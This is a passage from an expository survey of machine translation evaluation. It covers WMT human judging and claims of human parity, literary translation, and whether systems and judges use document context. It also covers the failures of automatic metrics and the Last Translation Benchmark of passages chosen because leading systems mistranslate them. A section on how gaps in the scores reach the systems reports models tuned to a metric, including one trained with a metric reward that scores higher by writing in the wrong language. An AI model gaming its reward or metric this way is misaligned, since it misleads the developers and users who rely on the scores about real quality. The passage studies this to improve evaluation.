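More marks don't necessarily mean better judgment, and there is no answer key to settle which group judged better. The professionals marked 65% of the errors the second group had marked, and the second group marked 52% of the professionals'. For segments averaging about 35 tokens, 4.66 errors is a strict count. It includes blemishes that Popov and colleagues say even native speakers might overlook, and it covers the human translation as well as the machine translations.

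The translators also rated each segment from 1 to 100 for accuracy (faithfulness to the source) and fluency. The table gives the average ratings for the top three entries. Dubformer is a company that specialises in dubbing video, and Claude 3.5 is a general-purpose model from Anthropic. The last column gives the MQM score, calculated from the errors the translators marked, and lower is better.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of the two | MQM penalty |
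|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 | 9.38 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 | 8.21 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 | 9.27 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy while still trailing them in fluency. The 2020 Czech study found the same split. It holds only for the best systems, since the other five trailed the human translation on accuracy as well. The work comes mostly from Yandex, a Russian technology company with a system in the comparison, but that system finished sixth of eight on accuracy and third on fluency.

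The table also shows how much the ranking depends on the scoring formula. The human translation narrowly comes first by the average of the two ratings. It comes third by the MQM penalty, because most errors severe enough to carry a weight of 5 are errors of accuracy. The score Popov and colleagues prefer, which adds up the severities of all the errors, gives a three-way statistical tie. The MQM penalty is probably the better measure for a contract or a set of instructions, because it punishes changes of meaning. For an advertisement or a novel, the human's lead in fluency may matter more.

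The systems in this study date from 2024, and developers have replaced the general-purpose models among them several times since, so the human advantage in fluency may have shrunk or vanished. The finding about judges should hold for longer, because it concerns people and the time they are given. On the segments in this study, WMT's judgments put seven of the eight translations in one statistical cluster, while the professionals' ratings separated the eight into seven clusters. Translations that tie in the official ranking can therefore differ in ways that more careful readers would notice.

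### The 2026 round

WMT changed its judging again in 2026, when it adopted the side-by-side method that Zouhar and colleagues proposed. It also shows judges the weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation goes on. The purpose was to have people evaluate every submission, whereas in earlier years WMT had used automatic scores to choose which systems they would judge.

Across 23 language pairs, the judges scored about 102,000 items and marked about 561,000 errors in the output of 48 systems. Kanojia and colleagues, who had entered the competition, recomputed the rankings from the released scores for 16 of the pairs. Six of those pairs included two kinds of human translation, one written from scratch and the other made by post-editing machine output.

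Translation from scratch ranked first among the 44 entries in those 16 pairs. This looks like a reversal of 2025, but the lead may be small. Dynamic sampling means that judges scored different systems on different segments, and Kanojia and colleagues call the ranking descriptive only. On identical segments, which allow a safer comparison, translation from scratch scored 5.7 points above the team's own entry, which mixed outputs from seven models. Six of the strongest systems (including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and several built for the competition) averaged about 5.3 points above the same entry in the six language pairs that had a human translator. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of segments, so they show only that the best systems and the human translators were close.

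The human translators' clearest advantage was on spoken material. Their translations from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshots. The judges worked from the original video, while the supplied transcripts contained recognition errors, as in 2025. The two sets of scores cover different languages and documents, but they suggest that much of the remaining human lead comes from hearing and seeing what the text leaves out.

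The team's own entry finished thirteenth, but on more routine material, 295 segments of software text, it scored 0.3 points above human translation from scratch, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.0. That interval is too wide to establish parity, since either the human or the machine translation could be better by about three points.

The rank of the post-edited translations depended on how scores were averaged. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, post-editing came eighth, behind six of the competing systems. When they averaged within each document and then over documents, it came second. A spoken clip is one segment, while a software document can have up to 37. In the sample of documents on which judges scored the team's entry, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Averaging over documents therefore gives far more weight to speech, the material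 on which people do best. Neither method is obviously wrong, and WMT's release doesn't state which one the official ranking uses.

Eighth place for post-editing is surprising, since a professional who corrects a good machine translation should produce something at least as good. The translators may have started from weaker output than the best systems produce, or left errors in place because the sentences read smoothly. The human judges preferred translation from scratch to post-editing, but an automatic scorer ranked the two in the opposite order. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an average rank of 1.3 for post-editing, the best of any entry, and 13.3 for translation from scratch.

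The other ten of the 16 pairs had no human translation of either kind, so the 2026 round can rank systems on them but can't show whether any reached human parity. These pairs were from English into Armenian, Belarusian, Indonesian, Kazakh, Korean, Russian, Thai, Ukrainian and both simplified and traditional Chinese. The team's entry averaged 81.0 in Armenian and 67.5 in Belarusian, but a professional Belarusian translator might have scored 70 or 95 with the same judges. A human standard would have been especially informative for Kazakh and Belarusian. It was also missing for Russian, the language in which the 13 professionals had found people and machines so evenly matched.

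### Literary translation

Experts have preferred human translations most consistently in literature. For *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), Thai, Karpinska and colleagues collected paragraphs from world literature with published English translations. Expert judges preferred the human version to a machine translation 84% of the time. The machine translation systems came before ChatGPT, and the result is now mainly a baseline.

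More recently, *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compared more than 2,000 translations of literary paragraphs in four language pairs, produced by published translators and nine machine systems, including large language models. Students who marked errors with MQM rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machines'. When judges used a simpler method, picking the best and worst of a few versions, they chose the human translation as the best 80% to 100% of the time.

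Literary translators often depart from the original wording to keep a joke or a rhythm, and a judge looking for errors may mark each departure but find little to mark in a flat, literal version. Zhang and colleagues found that even the newest language models in their study translated more literally than people and with less variety. Counting errors is a poor way to detect this, which is another reason for caution about the high literary scores at WMT, where judges also mark errors.

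Readers who aren't experts may prefer different translations than experts do. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation* (2024), Wu and colleagues had a team of language model agents, with roles such as translator and editor, translate Chinese web novels into English. Readers who saw only the English preferred the agents' version to the human reference. Such readers can judge whether a chapter is enjoyable but not whether it is faithful to the original, so they may prefer a fluent translation that drops a difficult sentence to a faithful one that keeps it.

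These studies disagree partly because they used different human translators. A published translation of a novel usually takes months and has an editor, while a web novel may have been translated quickly by a volunteer. Preferences between short passages also can't show whether a character's way of talking stays the same over 400 pages. The systems in both recent studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the experts' preference for published human translations may not hold against 2026 models.

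### Rare, serious errors

Blind comparisons measure average quality well, but they can miss the rare, serious errors behind Bar-Hillel's case for a post-editor. If a system reverses the meaning of one segment in a thousand, and the judges give that segment 0 instead of 90, the system's average falls by 0.09 points. Kanojia and colleagues could estimate their own entry's average only to within about 0.6 points either way, even with 7,666 scored segments.

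The judges may never see a disastrous error. WMT's English texts for 2025 contained 384 segments across five kinds of writing. If a system makes a disastrous error once in a thousand segments, there is a 68% chance that none of the 384 contains one. If the judges find none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130 segments, at 95% confidence. At about 120 words a segment, that would be one such error in about every 15,000 words, which is roughly a week's work for a professional translator.

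Larger tests help with errors that are merely uncommon. In the 2026 data, 15.0% of the segments from Kanojia and colleagues' entry scored below 50, compared with 10.8% for human post-editing, so some professional work scores badly too. But a score below 50 doesn't show whether a passage is clumsy or dangerous. WMT's method can count both hard-to-read text and a serious change of meaning, such as a reversed instruction, as major errors, and the 2026 release doesn't include error types.

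Speed makes this worse, because judges who spend half a minute on a smooth paragraph can easily overlook a missing "not" and score the segment as excellent. A wrong number also lowers the score as much in a social media post as it would in a dosage table. To learn how often leading systems make errors that a competent translator wouldn't, researchers need either far more text than a yearly competition can pay people to judge, or texts selected because the systems get them wrong, as in the Last Translation Benchmark.

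## Experiments on context, human judges and automatic scores

Controlled experiments can show what a translation system or a judge took into account, which an average score from a blind comparison doesn't. Researchers deliberately corrupt one thing, such as the text before a sentence, and check whether the translation or its score gets worse.

### Whether systems use the surrounding text

Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva (2025), in *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding*, give an example in which the correct pronoun depends on the previous sentence. A man works in an amusement park, and the next sentence is "It was closed for the season." German has three pronouns that can translate "it", and the choice depends on the gender of the noun. *Vergnügungspark* (amusement park) is masculine, so the translation has to begin with *Er*. A system given only the second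 sentence lacks this information and would probably use *Es*, the usual word for "it".

The choice can also depend on the translation so far. Suppose an earlier paragraph put the man in a pub. A translator who called it *die Kneipe* would now need *Sie*, and one who called it *das Lokal* would need *Es*. The English is the same in both cases, so a system also has to keep track of its own German.

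*Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) tested whether language models rely on context when they translate. Nine open models translated TED talks from English into German and French, with the five preceding sentences and their translations in the prompt. The researchers then replaced those sentences with sentences from another talk and, in a further run, with random tokens. A system that relies on the context should translate worse when the context is wrong.

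The best models' scores barely changed when the context was wrong. EuroLLM, a model with 9 billion parameters, had a COMET score of 86.3 in German with the right context, 85.7 with sentences from another talk and 85.2 with gibberish. This might only mean that most sentences in a talk make sense alone. So Mohammed and Niculae also used film subtitles in which a pronoun refers to a noun one to five sentences earlier, and swapped that noun for one of a different gender. A system that always followed the noun would change its pronoun too, which the test would count as wrong nearly every time.

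The table gives some English-to-German results. TowerInstruct is a language model with further training in translation. The small model is an ordinary translation network that Mohammed and Niculae trained from scratch on talks, with up to five preceding sentences as context.

| System | COMET, sentence alone | COMET, right context | Pronouns, sentence alone | Pronouns, right context | Pronouns, swapped noun |
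|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 85.8 | 86.3 | 29.7% | 29.6% | 21.8% |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 85.1 | 85.6 | 30.8% | 32.2% | 27.8% |
| Small translation model | 75.4 | 75.4 | 41.7% | 56.2% | 53.5% |

EuroLLM chose the right pronoun no more often with the right context than with none. Swapping the noun lowered its accuracy by about eight points, so it used the noun somewhat, but far from fully. The small model was ten points worse overall but much better at pronouns. Even so, its accuracy hardly fell when the noun changed, perhaps because other nearby words still indicated the gender.

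These accuracies are probably too low, because the measure misses correct pronouns that appear in unexpected places. Some of the models may also have seen the subtitles in training. The study's main limitation is the age of its models, since eight of the nine were Llama 2, from 2023, or built on it. It left out commercial models because part of the work required access to a model's internals. The study is good evidence that a higher overall score can hide a failure to use context, but weak evidence about how well today's leading systems use it.

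The later study by Mohammed and colleagues suggests that part of the problem lay in how the models produced their text. In greedy decoding, the program picks the likeliest token at every step. Mohammed and colleagues instead had each model draw 50 different translations of the same source and kept the translation h with the highest average similarity to the others:

h* = the h that maximises the average of u(h, y) over the translations y,

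where u is BLEU, the measure of word overlap. A pronoun that fits the context will presumably turn up in many of the 50, so a translation with a stray wrong one tends to lose.

On English texts with Portuguese translations, chosen for problems of this kind, TowerInstruct's F1 score for pronouns was 32 out of 100 when it saw one sentence at a time. The score rose to 50 with five earlier sentences and their translations, and to 60 when the program also chose among 50 drafts of each translation. Its score for consistency in translating repeated words rose from 77 to 85 and then to 90. So the model had information that its default output didn't reflect. Models that draft and revise before answering may get some of the same benefit, but Mohammed and colleagues didn't test any in that mode.

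### Whether judges record inconsistency

A system that loses track of earlier paragraphs should lose points when judges can see the whole document. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scrambling documents.

Kim and colleagues took news, social media and fiction from WMT's 2025 English-Korean test, with translations by nine systems and one human. In a coherent document, all the segments came from the same translator. In a mixed document, the source text stayed in its original order but each segment's translation came from a randomly chosen translator, so style and terminology kept changing. They also showed segments alone, without the rest of the document. Ten professional translators, all native Korean speakers, judged the translations. Each of the 3,070 translated segments appeared in all three conditions and had two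 judges in each, for a total of 18,420 judgments. The judges used ESA, marking errors and then scoring each segment out of 100, and didn't know that some documents were mixtures.

Korean makes such a mixture easy to notice because the verb at the end of a sentence shows how formally the writer is addressing the reader. In one mixed document from social media, three consecutive sentences ended in the plain style of written narration, the formal polite style and the informal polite style, respectively, though nothing in the English called for a change.

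| Average per judged segment | Segment alone | Coherent document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors marked | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Share with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Seconds spent | 76 | 61 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones. Kim and colleagues used an equivalence test to check that they hadn't missed a larger difference for lack of data. The test starts from the assumption that the averages differ by at least three points, and the data ruled that out. In 308 cases where the same judge had scored the same segment both ways, the mixed version scored 1.0 point higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0.04 points lower to 2.05 points higher.

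The error marks didn't cluster where one translator's text met another's either. In both kinds of document, about 50% of the marks fell in the first or last fifth of a segment. The evidence that rankings stay the same is weaker. Five of the 45 pairs of translators swapped order between the two conditions, and the uncertainty was too wide to rule out more reordering than Kim and colleagues had set as acceptable.

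To check whether the mixtures were incoherent enough to notice, Kim and colleagues showed three researchers 102 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair covered the same six segments, but one was a single translator's work and the other was a mixture. When asked which read like the work of one consistent translator, the researchers picked the coherent passage in 87.3% of the pairs.

Kim and colleagues blame the scoring form for the gap between these results. A document's score E is the average of the scores of its n segments,

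E = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n,

and every error mark has to go on particular words inside one segment. But a change of speech level is a relation between segments. Each of the three Korean sentences is fine alone, and when they clash, no single one is clearly at fault. The instructions did tell judges to mark inconsistencies and lower the segment's score, so the form doesn't forbid it, but a judge has to decide which sentence to blame. Doing so barely changes the result. Documents had about 13 segments on average, so ten points off one segment lowers the document's score by less than 0.8.

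The judges did seem to react to coherence. Scores for isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for coherent ones. Judges may have considered the segments of a coherent document together, and gone back to judging them separately when the document wasn't coherent.

Still, the experiment doesn't prove that the judges noticed the mixtures and had nowhere to say so. The researchers who spotted the coherent passages were not the judges, and they saw both versions together, which makes a difference much easier to notice. A translator reading a single mixed document might have missed the changes. The study also covers one language pair and one scoring method, with nearly 45% of its judgments on two literary documents. Mixing translators makes tone and terms inconsistent but doesn't produce mistakes such as a wrong pronoun.

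Whichever explanation is right, the scores didn't register the incoherence, and that matters for the parity results. In 2018, judges preferred human translations of Chinese news to the machine's when they compared complete articles. WMT's judges also see whole documents, but they score them segment by segment, so a human translator who keeps a character's voice consistent may get no credit for it. A machine that is more consistent than a hurried professional wouldn't get credit either, so we can't tell from the experiment whether humans or machines would gain from a better scoring form. WMT's 2026 method puts several translations on one screen, which may help judges notice differences in consistency, but Kim and colleagues didn't test it.

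Judges also miss errors inside single segments, as the English-Russian study with 13 professional translators showed. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 600 English-Russian translations, found that WMT's judges had marked only 12.3% of the errors that an expert marked, while a second expert marked 46.8%. For the most serious errors, the shares were 26.6% and 65.3%. Experts often disagree with each other, but WMT's judges missed far more errors than that disagreement can explain.

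Language models can now judge translations much better than the metrics that developers have mostly relied on. Popov and colleagues developed ORBIT, a set of instructions and examples that turns general-purpose models into judges. Its strongest version merges the error lists of three models. It found 60.3% of an expert's errors and 82.0% of the serious ones, and its marks matched the expert's about as often as a second expert's did. It cost about a twentieth as much as human experts. So a program can find errors inside a segment as well as an expert can, at least in English-Russian translation.

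### Where automatic scores go wrong

None of the 14 automatic metrics that Kim and colleagues tested could tell coherent documents from mixed ones. Six score each segment separately, so they could not detect the difference. The other eight score longer stretches of text, though some cut off long documents. FALCON, one of these eight, has GPT-4.1 check a whole document against nine coherence criteria. It scored coherent documents an average of 0.04 points higher than mixed ones.

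Using context can even lower a system's score. Mohammed and colleagues found that a version of COMET that needs no reference translation tended to score translations made sentence by sentence above those made with context, while other metrics did the opposite. When they read the translations, they found the two kinds about equally fluent and correct, but the sentence-by-sentence ones were shorter.

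A 2026 experiment has a similar problem. Kanojia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a written description of the video or screenshot that went with a text, and the models' translations scored no better. But the scores came from MetricX, which in this set-up compares a translation only with the written source, so they might not have reflected information that a model got only from the description.

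The same researchers found a much cruder failure while building their competition entry from the output of seven models: their automatic scores often favored translations in the wrong language. Three metrics scored the candidate translations of 3,277 documents without a reference, and the researchers chose one translation per document by combining the rankings from two of the metrics. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were errors by the program, which confuses Indonesian with Malay. Most of the other 145 were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task asked for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Of the 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, 54 had a chosen translation in another language.

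One of them was a transcript of dialogue from an old film. EuroLLM had translated it into Russian and Gemini into Kazakh. On MetricX, where 0 is perfect and 25 is worst, the Russian version got 1.65 and the Kazakh version 2.58. The Russian version was also the best on the other two metrics, so no weighting of the three would have rejected it. It presumably conveyed the dialogue well, and none of the metrics penalized it enough for being in Russian, the wrong language.

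Letting the candidates vote didn't solve the problem. When Kanojia and colleagues took the three top-ranked candidates and chose the one that agreed best with the other two, 87 flagged documents remained, because several models had slipped into the same wrong language and so supported one another. An outside check worked better. The team converted each candidate's MetricX result into a standardised score F, where higher is better, and then applied a penalty to any candidate that the identification program placed in the wrong language:

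F − 3p,

where p is the program's confidence. In the film dialogue, the Russian version had led the Kazakh one by 0.82 to 0.71. The program was certain that it was Russian, so p was 1, its score fell to −2.18, and the Kazakh version won. With this rule, the program flagged none of the winners.

Human judges later found a failure that the language check couldn't catch. They rated the method's choices within two points of the strongest systems on the same segments when the translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points lower when it came from an open model built specially for translation. These specialised models still scored well on automatic metrics. On documents with a video or screenshot, TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score in 11 of the 16 language pairs. This may be because developers tune translation models on the same families of metrics.

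The metrics are good at separating usable translations from broken ones, but poor at ranking fairly good translations against each other. Kanojia and colleagues checked pairs of translations from the 2025 test and found that each metric gave the higher score to the translation people had scored higher only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This helps explain why systems can score well on automatic metrics but poorly with human judges. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) discuss the 2024 entry from the translation company Unbabel, which dominated WMT's automatic scores while human judges preferred other systems. They think Unbabel had clearly optimised it for COMET. In Kim and colleagues' data from the 2025 test, GemTrans was in the top group on three of six metrics, but human judges of coherent documents put it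 in the fifth group of six. In 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the references that Kanojia and colleagues had built, 23% of which it had supplied itself, but human judges ranked it eighth.

GemTrans's scores may also be a sign that judges sometimes respond to a document as a whole. Its segments scored 86.4 alone and 86.5 in mixed documents, but 82.8 in documents translated entirely by GemTrans. The drop could be chance, since another system gained nearly four points when judges saw its segments together.

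### How gaps in the scores reach the systems

Developers use metrics to choose between versions of a model, to pick the best of several outputs, and as rewards in training, so development does little to remove errors that don't lower the score. The problem starts with human judges, because a metric trained on their scores is unlikely to learn to penalize a change of speech level if the judges don't. And if a document with three speech levels earns the same reward as one with a single level, training on that reward doesn't teach the model to keep the level consistent.

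Popov and colleagues found a small case of bad judgments spreading in this way. When they gave a language model error marks from WMT's judges as examples, its F1 score for finding errors fell slightly, from 39.3 with no examples to 37.0. Examples that several experts had agreed on made the model better at finding errors.

Optimizing for a metric can also introduce new errors. Kanojia and colleagues cite Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), who searched large pools of translations for the ones COMET scored highest and found untranslated copies of the source and translations with wrong numbers. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who showed that a multilingual model trained with a metric as its reward can score higher by writing in the wrong language.

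These errors need not be permanent. Language models probably learn most of what they know about consistent writing from ordinary text, where documents usually keep to one speech level, and they do so without any translation metric. Weak metrics are a reason to expect slower progress on these errors than on errors that lower scores, but they are not evidence that the models cannot avoid them.

Developers could correct for a metric's bias with a fairly small number of human judgments. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to the comparison of two systems. Scoring more text with a biased metric makes the result more precise but no less biased. The method therefore has people score some of the segments and uses them to measure how far off the metric is:

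estimated lead = λ × M₁ + (H − λ × M₂).

Here M₁ is one system's average lead in metric scores on segments that people haven't scored. On segments that people have scored, H is its average lead in human scores and M₂ is its average lead in metric scores. The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose a metric puts system A 4 points ahead of system B on 10,000 segments. On another 200 segments, the metric has A ahead by 4.5 points, but human judges have B ahead by 1. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4 + (−1 − 4.5) = −1.5, so B leads by 1.5 points. The metric increases B's lead from the judges' 1 point to 1.5 because it shows that the 200 segments happened to suit A slightly better than the rest did.

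When there are many more unscored segments than scored ones, the metric saves a share of human judgments of about r², where r is the segment-level correlation between the leads given by people and those given by the metric. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves about a quarter of the judgments. But the estimate is unbiased only as a prediction of what the human scores would have been. If the scoring form doesn't capture incoherence, the corrected figure won't either. Verification rules, which are written conditions that a correct translation of a particular passage must meet, avoid this problem by specifying the error in advance.

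### Accuracy against naturalness

A translation can also lose points for flaws that no one could have avoided. Flamich and colleagues argue that beyond a certain level of quality, a system can gain accuracy only by giving up naturalness, and vice versa.

They define accuracy with a function Δ, which measures how far a translation is from the meaning of the source or of a reference translation, and which takes its lowest value when the meaning is the same. A system's accuracy is

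A = −(average Δ over all source texts and the system's translations of them).

Naturalness is a property of everything a system writes, so a single sentence doesn't have a value for it. Let Q be the distribution of the system's translations over a typical mix of source texts, and let R be the distribution of text in the target language that serves as the standard, ideally text that people originally wrote in it. Then

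N = −D(Q, R),

where D is a measure of distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A system is perfectly natural if no critic, however sharp, could reliably tell its translations as a body from ordinary writing. By this definition, a system that ignored its input and printed a random paragraph of ordinary English would be perfectly natural and useless.

Let A(N) be the best accuracy any system could reach with a naturalness of at least N. A(N) can't rise as N rises, because requiring more naturalness can rule out systems but can't add any.

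The function is also concave (its graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points), as long as D is convex in Q. If a fair coin decides which of two systems translates each text, the combination's accuracy is the average of theirs, and because D is convex, its naturalness is at least the average. The combination therefore does at least as well as the point halfway between the two systems, and changing the coin's odds gives the same result for every other point on the line. In practice, each further gain in naturalness tends to reduce accuracy by more than the last.

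This mathematics still allows a flat curve, on which the most accurate system is also perfectly natural. That would require the system's translations to have exactly the same distribution as the standard for the target language. Flamich and colleagues argue that this standard should not depend on the source language, so a match would be an extraordinary coincidence. Their proof therefore establishes that the curve can't rise, but their claim that it falls rests on a plausible argument about languages.

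Their definition of naturalness is also stricter than a reader's. Even flawless English translations of German town council minutes would differ from ordinary English writing in subject matter, so some of the distance D may have nothing to do with style.

The conflict is easiest to see in a single sentence. *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* says that the speaker's teacher is nice and that she is a woman. "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but leaves out that she is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. A translator with the whole paragraph can often avoid the choice by writing "she" in the next sentence, so context should make the trade-off milder, though it won't remove it everywhere. Japanese honorifics, for example, repeatedly express the relation between speakers, and preserving them all in English would require an awkward paraphrase each time.

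To estimate the curve, Flamich and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English text in WMT's 2024 test. They measured accuracy with chrF or COMET, and naturalness by the probability a small language model assigned to the German. Then they picked the best translation of each text under many weightings of the two. The curve fell and bent as the theory predicts. Probability is a rough measure of naturalness, because language models also assign high probability to bland, formulaic sentences.

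The systems that took part in 2024 all lay below this curve, and those that judges liked best lay closest to it. Flamich and colleagues also compared the systems using human error marks. Among weak systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but among the best, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's entry was strong on accuracy and weaker on fluency, as expected of a system tuned for COMET. The English-Russian study fits the same pattern, with the best systems of 2024 ahead on accuracy and the human translator ahead on fluency.

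A single score doesn't show where a translation lies on this curve. Human translators face the same trade-off between accuracy and naturalness, so it doesn't put machines below human level. But it can't explain writing *Es* where the German needs *Er*, or translating into Russian when a reader asked for Kazakh, because those mistakes make a translation less accurate without making it more natural.

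## Examples collected because leading systems mistranslate them

Average scores can hide rare, serious errors, so in 2026, for the eighth year in a row, WMT invited researchers to add test sets aimed at particular weaknesses. Ordinary texts have also become too easy to reveal these weaknesses. Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that judges almost always rated the top systems in WMT's 2024 test between 90 and 100. Some researchers therefore now collect passages that the best systems get wrong instead of sampling text. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for the Last Translation Benchmark, released in September 2026.

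### How contributors collected the examples

A contributor chooses a source and a target language, which can be as specific as the Swiss German of Zurich, and enters a text, image, recording or video with a correct translation. The project's website runs the input through up to ten systems, including Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The contributor reads the output, works out what went wrong and writes verification rules for that passage. A language model then marks each translation pass or fail on each rule. The site accepts the example only if the contributor's translation passes all the rules and at most two of the ten automatic ones do.

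Another contributor fluent in both languages then reviews the example, checking that readers would notice the error and care about it, and that a skilled translator with the same input could avoid it. The guidelines exclude "We looked for a match" because nobody could tell whether the speakers wanted a fire or a game, but they allow the sentence if it begins "We wanted to start a fire".

Between May and 1 September 2026, 3,456 examples in 109 languages passed this process. About 94% are text, averaging 19 words, and 73% involve translating into English. Each example has 1.8 rules on average. The 260 contributors came from 177 institutions, and those with at least ten accepted examples could become co-authors of the dataset.

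This selection makes the benchmark a stress test. If at most two of ten systems may pass any example, the ten can't average more than 20%, however well they translate in general. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a system mistranslates most sentences, or even most difficult ones. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The only hint of this rate is that contributors needed about ten attempts for each valid example, even though they were trying to defeat the systems and could see the result of every attempt.

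Programs can search for hard passages too. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite a text repeatedly to make it harder for a chosen translation system, and the rewritten texts were also harder for other systems. But such searches often produce text that nobody would write, which is one reason the later project relied on people.

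### Scores with and without the rules

To compare systems, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues selected 911 text examples, favouring the hardest and balancing the language pairs. They ran 29 models on them, including 19 that contributors had never seen on the website. The table shows how often some of these models passed every rule, with Google's open model Gemma 4 as the checker. It also shows ratings out of 100 from 22 independent judges fluent in the languages, who scored translations of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with the rules on screen.

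| Translation | Passed every rule | Judges' rating, rules hidden | Judges' rating, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | not rated | not rated |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7% | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

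The human score of 99.1% is almost certainly higher than a translator would get on seeing these examples for the first time. The person who wrote each human translation also wrote the rules for marking it, after seeing what ten systems had got wrong.

The independent judges had no stake in the rules, and they still preferred the human translations. The human lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 4.4 points without the rules, but it grew to 22.7 when the judges could see them. The judges may have missed errors without the rules, as WMT's judges did in the English-Russian study, or the rules may have led them to give one detail more weight than they otherwise would have. The ratings of the human translations rose by 9.4 points, so the rules probably also explained some choices that had looked like mistakes.

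The weaker systems' failures were plain even without the rules. Google Translate scored 39.4, in the range that the judging instructions describe as needing a major rewrite. The rules and the judges ranked the seven translations that the judges rated in the same order, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.7 Plus swapped places.

The published scores cover models available by the summer of 2026. Stronger models released since then would probably pass more of the 911 examples. Anyone who tests them will have to watch for contamination, because the examples, rules and human translations are all public. Later versions of the benchmark will use newer systems to screen new examples, so only scores on the same version can show progress.

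### What the systems get wrong

Two linguists drew up a list of difficulties from a subset of the examples, and a language model then labelled the whole collection, often giving an example several labels. It applied the label for metaphor, which includes idioms, 1,086 times, the one for cultural knowledge 986 times and the one for words with several senses 948 times. These counts depend partly on what contributors thought to try, so they don't measure how common each difficulty is in ordinary text.

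Some examples depend on information that the source only implies. One is a sentence to be translated into Czech, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Only men can hold the men's record, so these nurses are men. English "nurse" fits a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used its plural, *sestry*. The contributor wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word closer to "health workers" than to "nurses". This is less precise, but the translation passes because the rule concerns only gender.

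Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, measured how well models use pronouns to identify a person's gender when translating from English into Italian. Their sentences come in pairs that differ in one pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The correct Italian is *la bibliotecaria* for a woman and *il bibliotecario* for a man. A system that always chose the masculine would never get both sentences of a pair right.

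The best language model that Manna and colleagues tested, TowerInstruct, gave the right gender in 58.6% of single sentences, but got both sentences of a pair right only 36.7% of the time. mBART, an older translation network, got 38.5% of the pairs right. All three language models in the study were small and based on Llama 2, from 2023, so these figures don't describe today's leading systems. But the paper also includes ChatGPT output from September 2025 that translated a housekeeper called "he" as the feminine *la governante* and a farmer called "she" as the masculine *il contadino*.

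*ConGA* (2026) found that when the source gave no clue to a person's gender, two language models chose masculine forms far more often than feminine ones. This is a bias rather than a misreading, since a human translator with the same text would also have to guess, ask or reword.

Systems can mistranslate words with several senses even when the context makes the meaning clear. One example is an academic notice that begins "Dissatisfied with EACL paper decisions?" and invites researchers to submit their rejected papers to a workshop. An academic paper in German is an *Artikel* or a *Paper*, while *Papier* normally means the material. Most systems wrote *Papier*, and Gemma 4 wrote *Paper*. The error is mild, because German researchers would find *Papier* odd but still understand the notice. There are 187 labels for keeping to the vocabulary of a particular field, as this notice requires.

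Mistakes with idioms can do more damage. In one Hindi example, a speaker suggests booking another option because there is only *unnees bees ka phark*, literally a "nineteen-twenty difference", meaning the two are practically the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the literal phrase. Llama 4 Maverick wrote that there was a difference of 19 to 20 thousand, which an English reader might well take for a price.

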